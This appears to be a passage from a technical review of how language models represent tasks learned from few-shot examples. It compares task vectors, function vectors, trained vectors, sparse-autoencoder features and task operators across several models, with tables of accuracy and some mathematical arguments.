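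If the final colon holds the task, its state should improve as the model sees more examples. The researchers extracted vectors after 0 to 32 examples, and on 12 of the 14 tasks, the vectors' accuracy rose roughly in step with ordinary few-shot accuracy. The exceptions were two counting tasks, in which the model has to say how many colours or fruits are in a list of three words. Gemma 3 improved a lot at counting with more examples, but even after 32, the vectors recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy in all three model sizes.

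This doesn't settle whether the missing information is somewhere else. Counting may require the model to track intermediate results across several tokens or layers, so that no single state holds the whole procedure. Or one state may hold the procedure, but overwriting that state may destroy something from earlier layers that the procedure needs. Adding function vectors avoids the second problem, but the DeepMind study reports that they also worked poorly on such tasks. That makes the first explanation somewhat more likely. In Qwen3, counting tasks also fell short of half, but translation into French and picking the first of five words failed too, and neither seems to need much tracking.

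#### Function vectors at other tokens

The team repeated the search for useful tokens with function vectors taken from prompts with eight examples. They ranked the heads separately for each task and token, and used 16 heads in Qwen3 4B, 32 in the 8B model and 64 in the 14B model. In all three, effective function vectors came mainly from the final colon, just like task vectors. Because the team chose new heads for each token, this result can't simply reflect heads that Todd and colleagues would have selected for the last token.

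The function vectors that failed on Gemma 3 used up to 80 heads in the largest model. Overwriting worked on the same models, so a usable representation of the task exists at the final colon. The failure therefore seems to come from how the team chose, combined or scaled the heads' outputs.

When an answer has several parts, the vectors for the later parts form at the commas between them, so the final colon isn't the only useful place to extract a vector.

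### Vectors trained to work at a chosen place

All these experiments treat a successful insertion as a clue to where the model keeps the task. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found that a vector can work in places where the model probably never puts one. They don't extract their vectors from a few-shot prompt. They choose a layer and a token, add a vector $\theta$ there, and use gradient descent to find the $\theta$ that minimises

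$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

for zero-shot queries $x$ with correct answers $y$. The model's own weights stay the same.

With eight demonstrations in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored a little under 80% on average across seven tasks (capitals, capitalised first letters, antonyms and four kinds of text classification). The table shows the average accuracy in percent with each kind of vector. Layer 16 is the middle of the model.

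| Where the vector goes | Task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 38 | 37 | 83 |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2 | 3 | 78 |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18 | 32 | 86 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19 | 6 | 82 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18 | 0 | 51 |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight demonstrations in the prompt | 56 | 75 | 85 |

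The trained vector works almost as well at the fourth token as at the last one, and it also works at very early layers. On film reviews, a vector at the first layer reached 93%, slightly better than fine-tuning with LoRA, which adjusted twice as many parameters. In a few-shot prompt, the last token can have collected almost no information from the demonstrations by the first layer, so the model can't normally have the task there. Success at a given token and layer therefore shows only that the rest of the model can use a suitable vector from there, not that the model stores the task there in an ordinary run.

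The table makes the comparison with extracted vectors look fairer than it is. Layer 16 is later than the layers where function vectors usually work best. At the fourth token, the researchers take the extracted vectors from the matching position in a few-shot prompt. If they count from the start of the prompt, that position often comes before the end of the first example, too early for any vector to contain the task. These weaknesses don't affect the objection, which rests on the trained vector's own scores.

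This objection weakens some conclusions more than others. Hendel and colleagues insert a state at the layer it came from, without adjusting its contents to raise accuracy. When this works, the model's own state at that layer must contain usable information about the task. The objection does affect the further claim that the model mainly relies on that state, which needs separate support from experiments like the one with conflicting demonstrations. For function vectors, the objection undermines any conclusion drawn from the layer where researchers add the summed head outputs. It affects the choice of heads much less, because in that step each output is put back where it came from.

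#### Which heads read a vector

Yang and colleagues also traced what the model does with a trained vector after it goes in. When a later head attends to the last token, it transforms whatever is there with its value matrix $W_V$ and its output matrix $W_O$. If the hidden state includes $\theta$, the head's output gains the extra term

$$c\,W_O W_V\,\theta$$

where $c$ is the head's attention weight on that token. (This ignores normalisation and any change in the attention weights.)

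To test whether this is the main route, Yang and colleagues computed $W_O W_V\theta$ for every head after the insertion layer, summed the results, and rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$. They inserted this vector in place of the original and added $\theta$ only at the final layer. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, while the same procedure with MLPs restored far less.

They then estimated how strongly each head's output affects the probability of the right answer when the vector is present. Setting the outputs of the 10% of later heads with the largest estimated effects to zero lowered accuracy far more than doing the same to random heads. Many of these heads are immediately after the insertion layer, and a second group is in the final layers. They attend more than random heads do to the last few tokens, and less to the first token of the prompt, which many heads attend to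 when they are inactive.

Head selection identifies the function-vector heads that write the task but not the heads that read it, and this result partly identifies those readers. But the evidence comes from trained vectors, so the model could use other heads to read the task in an ordinary few-shot run. The first group of readers also starts right after the layer that the researchers chose, so its position may depend on that choice.

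#### Does the late drop imply a non-linear step?

Unlike extracted vectors, trained vectors keep a useful part of their effect in late layers, although they also get weaker with depth. Late layers can therefore use task information if it comes in the right form. Extracted vectors probably fail there because of how they represent the task, not because it is too late to change the model's output.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference with an experiment on film reviews. For each insertion layer $\ell$, they looked for a matrix $W_\ell$ that predicts how a vector changes the final hidden state:

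$$\mathbf{h}'_{\text{final}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{final}} \approx W_\ell\,\theta$$

A new vector, built from this matrix and designed to raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative", worked about as well as the trained one at most layers, so a linear map captures most of the effect. For early layers, the map mainly rotates the vector towards the directions of the label words. A vector trained for a late layer already points towards the labels, and the map rotates it little and mostly changes its length.

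This only appears to contradict Todd and colleagues, who take the late drop as a sign of non-linear computation. Their argument considers only a linear effect that passes through the layers unchanged. If later layers have to rotate the vector before it can take effect, adding it too late will also fail, even if the rotation is linear. The drop shows that the model must transform the vector, but not whether that transformation is linear.

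Film reviews are also an easy case for a linear account. The vector can raise the scores of both labels by the same amount for every review, and the model's earlier processing of the text can determine which one it picks. Antonyms need a later step that combines the vector with the query, because raising the same words by the same amount every time can't produce "cold" for "hot" and "slow" for "fast". Both findings can therefore hold if the path is nearly linear for tasks with a fixed set of labels and has a larger non-linear part for tasks where every query has its own answer.

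### Models trained from scratch

Researchers can't vary the training of a large pre-trained model to see when a task vector appears. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to see whether such vectors always form. In the simplest case, each prompt shows inputs $x$ and outputs $w^\top x$, where the list of coefficients $w$ is the task. A three-layer model learned to estimate the output for new inputs. The researchers then copied the hidden state of an example's output to a placeholder token at the start of a prompt without examples.

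The vector carried information about the task, giving a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. Ordinary prompts with many examples did better. The vector worked only when each output in the prompt immediately followed its input. When the model was trained on prompts with a separate token between them, like the arrow that Hendel and colleagues used, the researchers found no sign of a task vector. They suggest that a pre-trained language model has already learned what an arrow means and summarises the task at that token, while a model trained from scratch treats it like any other position.

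Vectors were also clearest in models with three to five layers. In deeper models, the information seemed to spread over several layers, and no single layer stood out. With eight layers, predictions from the vector were almost random, although the model still learned well from examples in the prompt. The best layer also varied with the task. It was the second of three for linear functions and the third of six for sine functions.

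The eight-layer result is the clearest evidence that a model can learn from examples without forming a single portable vector. The researchers could also train a model to form one. They added a second training loss that penalises the model's errors when it is given a prompt without examples and the hidden state from a chosen layer. Models trained this way learned from examples about as well as those trained without the second loss, and their vectors worked nearly as well as the examples, as long as the chosen layer wasn't one of the first. The models also did as well or better on some prompts unlike those in training, such as one that switched to a new rule partway through.

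So whether the task is encoded in one place depends partly on the prompt layout, the model's depth and the training objective, even when few-shot accuracy is about the same. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the task from its prompt. These models are tiny and most of the tasks are numerical, so the result doesn't show that a large language model spreads simple word tasks across several places.

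## What the vectors contain and which tasks they fail to carry

A successful insertion shows that a vector contains something the model can use, but not what that is. Both original papers converted the vector into words with the model's own output step to get some idea of its contents.

### Decoding a vector into words

At the end of an ordinary run, the model normalises the last token's final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix $U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A researcher can put any vector of the right length through the same step:

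$$D(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)\big)$$

The most probable tokens are those $v$ points towards most strongly. Todd and colleagues list the top five for their function vectors in GPT-J, and Hendel and colleagues list the top ten for some of their task vectors in LLaMA 13B.

| Task | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | Paris, its, capital, central, Conc, cities, administrative, Los, Madrid, London |
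| Translation | English to French: "masc", "embr" and three symbols or character fragments | French to English: Mason, gram, immer, Santi, latin, utter, Span, Conc, English, equivalent |

For capitals, the function vector decodes only to possible answers, while the task vector also decodes to words that describe the task, such as "capital" and "administrative". Hendel and colleagues point out that such words never appear in the prompt. Some of the other tokens probably have nothing to do with the task, since "Conc" appears in both lists. Drawing strong conclusions from the difference between the two columns would be risky, because the models and list lengths also differ.

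Translation vectors from both methods decode poorly into tokens. The function vectors for French, German and Spanish share three of their top five tokens, all of them symbols or fragments. The top tokens therefore don't show why these vectors make GPT-J answer in different languages.

A vector can also decode to relevant words but have little effect on the model's answers, so readable contents are a poor guide to whether a vector works. The vector for naming an athlete's sport decodes to "basketball", "football", "soccer", "baseball" and "tennis", but Todd and colleagues found that it had little effect on GPT-J's zero-shot answers. The same was true of film-review sentiment, where the vector decodes to "positive" and "negative".

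### Rebuilding a function vector from its words

Todd and colleagues also tested directly whether the decoded words are enough. They took the probabilities $D(v_t)$ for a function vector $v_t$, kept only the top $k$ tokens, and called the result $Q_{tk}$. They then used optimisation to find a new vector that decodes to the same probabilities:

$$\hat{v}_{tk} = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{tk},\, D(v)\big)$$

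CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. Finally, they added the new vector to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Original vector | Matched to top 100 tokens | Matched to all 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
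| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

The vectors matched to 100 tokens reproduced the word probabilities almost perfectly but mostly failed at the task. The capitals task was the main exception, perhaps because pushing the model towards capital cities in general already helps a lot when the query names the country. For the other tasks, the top words leave out something the model needs to do the task.

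The last column is harder to interpret. A GPT-J vector has only 4,096 entries, so a perfect match on 50,000 probabilities would nearly recover the original vector, except for its length, which normalisation removes before decoding. The remaining shortfall could therefore come from small errors in the match or a wrong length, rather than from information that the vocabulary can't express. The scores for capitals are also very noisy, with standard deviations of 15 to 19 points, and matching more tokens made them worse.

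Hendel and colleagues decoded their task vectors but didn't try to rebuild them, so this result applies only to function vectors.

### Why neither vector is a fixed word offset

In many language models, related pairs of words differ by roughly the same vector. Subtracting the embedding of "France" from that of "Paris" and adding the difference to the embedding of "Italy" gives a vector close to the embedding of "Rome". A function vector might be only an offset of this kind.

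Todd and colleagues argue that antonyms rule this out, because the relation goes both ways. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the embeddings of "big" and "small", and suppose that adding a fixed offset $v$ always gives the antonym. Then

$$w + v = w' \qquad \text{and} \qquad w' + v = w$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$ and the two words would have the same embedding. The same reasoning excludes any task that returns to its starting point when repeated. For "next month", twelve steps from January lead back to January, so $12v = 0$.

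Models don't need to hit an embedding exactly, since they only have to score the right word highest. The argument survives this objection. Let $s(a,b)$ be the score of answer $b$ to query $a$ without the vector, and suppose that the vector adds a fixed boost $g(b)$ whatever the query is. To prefer the antonym to the query word in both directions, the model needs

$$s(\text{big},\text{small}) + g(\text{small}) > s(\text{big},\text{big}) + g(\text{big})$$

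$$s(\text{small},\text{big}) + g(\text{big}) > s(\text{small},\text{small}) + g(\text{small})$$

Adding the two lines cancels every $g$, so whether the sum holds depends only on the model's own scores. A fixed boost therefore can't make the model swap two words that it would otherwise repeat.

This leaves open the possibility that the model already favours the antonym over the query word and the vector only suppresses unrelated continuations, although the function vectors' loss of effect in late layers is evidence against this. The argument also doesn't show that the computation is non-linear, because a linear map that swaps two directions can turn a word into its antonym and back.

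The conclusion also holds for task vectors. Overwriting makes the last token's hidden state the same for every query, so no word embedding is left to shift.

### Combining function vectors

Words may not add up to a function vector, but function vectors can sometimes add up to a new task. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for copying the first item of a list, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first country in a list. They then computed

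$$v^{*}_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{first-capital}} + v_{\text{last-copy}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

If a function vector has separate parts for choosing an item and for transforming it, the combined vector should make the model output the last country's capital. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of these combined vectors and of vectors extracted directly from examples of the full task. The tests include queries that the models get wrong with ten demonstrations.

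| Task on the last item | GPT-J: few-shot | Extracted | Combined | Llama 2 70B: few-shot | Extracted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32 | 15 | 60 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Capitalise first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 | 67 | 60 | 68 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| English to French | 45 | 16 | 6 | 84 | 13 | 17 |

On capitals, GPT-J did nearly twice as well with the combined vector as with ten demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not bring out all of the model's ability at the task. The result isn't stable across models. In Llama 2 13B, the combined vector scored 37% and the extracted vector scored 73%.

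Both vectors clearly fail at translation. Llama 2 70B translated the last word correctly 84% of the time with demonstrations, but no more than 17% of the time with either vector.

### Splitting a task vector into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder shows a vector's parts in more detail. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder adds up the active features' directions. People can often work out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it most.

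Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this to hidden states from Gemma 1 2B. They computed their "task vector" by averaging the hidden states of the arrow tokens at layer 12.

Putting the vector straight through the autoencoder worked poorly. It activated more than ten features on average, mostly irrelevant ones, and the rebuilt vector had less effect. One reason is that the autoencoder had learned from individual hidden states, not averages. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ by gradient descent to minimise

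$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the model does on zero-shot prompts with the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises the total weight on features. Across several Gemma models, this method removed 50 to 80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining features had a recognisable role. One is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym appears. Kharlapenko and colleagues call features like this task-execution features. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of their total activation was on the arrows. Adding a single feature usually improved just one task, but the translation tasks shared a general feature and seemed to need another to specify the language.

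They also found task-detection features, which become active earlier in the prompt when an example completes the task. Disabling these also disabled the task-execution features, so the detection features in the demonstrations seem to activate the execution features at the arrow.

As with trained vectors, the clean-up step selects features because they improve the answer, so those features may not have mattered much in the original vector. They are also active on the arrows in ordinary few-shot prompts, which is better evidence that the model itself uses them. There is no similar evidence here for function vectors built from selected heads.

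### A working vector can carry the wrong task

In August 2026, researchers described on an online forum a set of function vectors that passed the usual checks but encoded a different task from the one in the demonstrations. The demonstrated task was to shift a month by $k$ places, so that "March" becomes "June" when $k = 3$. The researchers extracted vectors from Llama 3.2 3B for all twelve values of $k$, drawing the example months from six different sets and keeping the number of examples per prompt the same.

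Every vector passed three checks:

1. The model could do the task from the demonstrations.
2. Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
3. Adding the vectors to zero-shot prompts raised accuracy. Even for the worst set, average accuracy rose from 8% to 26%.

The researchers then looked at which month the model produced. They computed a margin, the share of correct answers minus the share of answers that were next to the queried month. They excluded $k = 0$, 1 and 11, where the two kinds of answer are hard to tell apart.

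| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

With the September-to-December vectors, the model gave a neighbouring month 95% of the time, regardless of $k$. The average accuracy hid this because a neighbouring month is right or nearly right for three of the twelve shifts. Vectors that worked for only those three shifts would score 25%, close to the 26% in the third check.

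The researchers attribute the failure to the number of distinct months in each prompt. Three months repeated over several examples may not be enough to identify the shift, and "give a neighbouring month" is a familiar alternative. But with demonstrations in the prompt, the model applied the right shift even to months that didn't appear in them, so the few-shot run must have contained information about $k$ that the function vector lost. No combination of layer and strength they tried gave a positive margin for the narrow sets.

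This is a single study of one model and one family of tasks. The narrow sets restrict which months appear as well as how many, so repeating a few examples from all twelve months would be a cleaner test of the proposed cause. Whatever the cause, an average gain in accuracy can't show which task a vector carries. Researchers can check for a plausible rival task by counting the answers that fit it, which takes no extra runs.

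The study doesn't show whether variety in the examples matters for hidden-state task vectors, because the Hendel procedure gave negative margins for every set of examples, including the one with all twelve months.

### Rules that one example can't define

A single example such as "Japan → Tokyo" nearly identifies the task, because the model already knows about capitals. An arbitrary rule takes more examples to identify. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA 7B strings of one to ten random letters, labeled 0 if shorter than six letters and 1 otherwise. One demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%, but on the string task the model needed more than seven to get above 80%.

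They then replaced the last token's hidden state in a zero-shot prompt with one from a few-shot prompt. This worked for the capitals task, but accuracy on the string task stayed near 50%, the level of random guessing.

Zheng and colleagues instead saved the hidden state at each demonstration's answer and copied these states into a prompt with the same number of demonstrations but different strings and random labels. Copying them in the middle layers restored much of the lost accuracy. They call these states distributed rule vectors. The table shows their results on several rules of this kind, in percent.

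| Rule | Few-shot | One task vector | Averaged task vector | States at all the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String length, letters a and b only | 78 | 57 | 61 | 66 |
| String length, all letters | 72 | 54 | 56 | 63 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 64 | 55 | 62 | 60 |
| $y \ge x$, 8 demonstrations | 57 | 50 | 51 | 53 |
| $y \ge x$, 16 demonstrations | 71 | 55 | 56 | 61 |

Zheng and colleagues report that the answer states beat the task vector on every rule. When the vector is averaged over many prompts, the answer states still lead by 2 to 7 points on every rule except the digit rule, where they trail by 2 points. The paper claims a win there too, which its own figures contradict. The answer states have an advantage in this comparison because they fill several positions, while a task vector fills one.

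In a further experiment, removing information about string length from the answer states hurt accuracy in early layers but made little difference around layer 13, where copying the states works. This suggests that the states hold more than a record of each string and its label, and that by then the model has turned the examples into something closer to a rule.

The single vector could also fail because overwriting erases the query's information at the last token, and the model may need several layers to work out a string's length. Nobody seems to have tested function vectors on these rules, so the result applies only to hidden-state vectors. Both kinds of vector also gave disappointing results on ordinary sentence classification.

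### The limits of a single blended example

Dong and colleagues derive a different limit from their conjecture that a task vector acts like one demonstration, blended from the real ones. In their simplified transformers, each demonstration is a pair of vectors $x_i$ and $y_i$. The model estimates the mapping between them with a matrix and applies it to the query $x$:

$$\hat{W} \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat{y} = \hat{W}x$$

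A task vector replaces all the pairs with a single blended pair $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The estimate then becomes

$$\hat{W} \propto \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top, \qquad \hat{y} \propto (\bar{x}\cdot x)\,\bar{y}$$

Every prediction is now a multiple of the same vector $\bar{y}$, and the query affects only its size and sign. The matrix that maps queries to predictions therefore has rank one.

A rank-one matrix can't swap upper and lower case. Let "a" be $(1,0)$ and "A" be $(0,1)$. Two separate demonstrations, "a → A" and "A → a", give the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, which swaps the two correctly. Adding the demonstrations together first gives $\bar{x} = \bar{y} = (1,1)$ and the rank-one matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$.

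$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second matrix sends both letters to $(1,1)$, halfway between the two answers. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a rank-one matrix sends every vector to the same line. If it sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both lie on that line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice returns $x$, so $c^2 = 1$, and the only swaps it can perform are $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

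To check this in a real model, Dong and colleagues built two-way tasks whose prompts mix both directions, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table shows LLaMA 7B's percent accuracy with ten demonstrations.

| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Few-shot, both mixed | Vector, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| Base verb and "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
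| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| Copy | – | – | 100 | 98 |
| Antonym | – | – | 83 | 73 |

The clearest result comes from switching letter case. The vector works when the task is only uppercase to lowercase or only lowercase to uppercase, but when the task mixes both directions, it gives the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. The two exceptions, copying and antonyms, fit the theory if copying corresponds to $y = x$ and antonyms to $y = -x$.

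Still, the theory can't apply literally to a large language model. If every prediction were a multiple of one vector, a task vector couldn't produce both "Paris" and "Rome" either. The model must get the individual capitals from its own weights, so the limit could apply at most to determining the direction of the task. Antonyms also have a simpler explanation, since "opposite" is the same relation both ways and there is no direction to determine.

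If one blended example is too little, several should help. Dong and colleagues tested this by inserting a different task vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt. With four demonstrations in Llama 13B, accuracy on two-way tasks rose slightly, from 67% without vectors to 70% with a vector at the last arrow only and 73% with one at every arrow.

These tests covered only hidden-state task vectors. Function vectors can produce antonyms in both directions, but antonyms are one of the exceptions to the limit, so this result does not show whether the limit applies to function vectors.

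### Task operators

A fixed vector also ignores part of what demonstrations do to an attention head. A head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so the more it gives to the demonstrations, the less remains for the query. Xiong and colleagues write this as an exact equation. Let $u$ be a head's combined value vector in a few-shot run, before the output matrix. Then

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would compute without the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention that goes to other tokens, and $b$ is what it gets from the demonstrations. If 80% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.2. A function vector adds to the running sum but doesn't scale down the heads' own zero-shot outputs at the layer where it is added.

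A task operator stores $w$ and $b$ for every head. Xiong and colleagues average them over 32 prompts and apply them in zero-shot runs at the template's fixed words, the query's words, and each token the model generates. $w$ and $b$ stay the same across queries, but $w\,u'$ changes because $u'$ depends on the query.

The biggest gains came on two tasks that depend on the order or repetition of items in the input. The table shows accuracy in percent for few-shot prompts (FS), task vectors (TV), function vectors (FV) and task operators (TO). All four models scored 0 without any of these.

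| Model | Reverse: FS | TV | FV | TO | Remove duplicates: FS | TV | FV | TO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44 | 2 | 0 | 39 | 24 | 0 | 16 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67 | 9 | 21 | 60 | 77 | 9 | 57 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22 | 1 | 2 | 31 | 34 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 6 | 6 | 52 | 38 | 2 | 2 | 28 |

Both kinds of vector fail on reversal, although the function vector keeps nearly a third of few-shot accuracy in Qwen3 8B. Task vectors also fail at removing duplicates in all four models, while function vectors fail at it only in the two Llama models. In Qwen3 8B, the function vector keeps about three quarters of few-shot accuracy on this task, and it did about as well when Xiong and colleagues repeated the test with ten samples of demonstrations.

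The pattern differs for multi-step reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3 8B scored 59% zero-shot and 91% with demonstrations. The task vector raised the zero-shot score to 74%, the function vector to 64% and the operator to 79%. All three recovered only part of the gain from demonstrations, and the function vector recovered the least.

Xiong and colleagues tested which parts of the operator matter in Qwen3 4B. Restricting it to the fixed template words made no real difference on translation, grammar and capitalisation, but reversal fell from 39% to 8% and removing duplicates from 17% to 9%. Much of the operator's advantage on these last two tasks therefore comes from acting on tokens outside the template. An intervention at one token is unlikely to reproduce either task, much as one vector fell short on counting in Gemma 3.

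They also removed either the scaling or the added part from the template-only operator, and accuracy fell to 0 on all five word and list tasks. They conclude that adding a fixed term isn't enough. But in their own comparison, the function vector, which only adds, scored 95% on capitalisation in the same model. This suggests a narrower reading, that the two parts of this operator depend on each other. If every head adds its full contribution from the demonstrations without first shrinking its own output, the total may be too large for the later layers to use.
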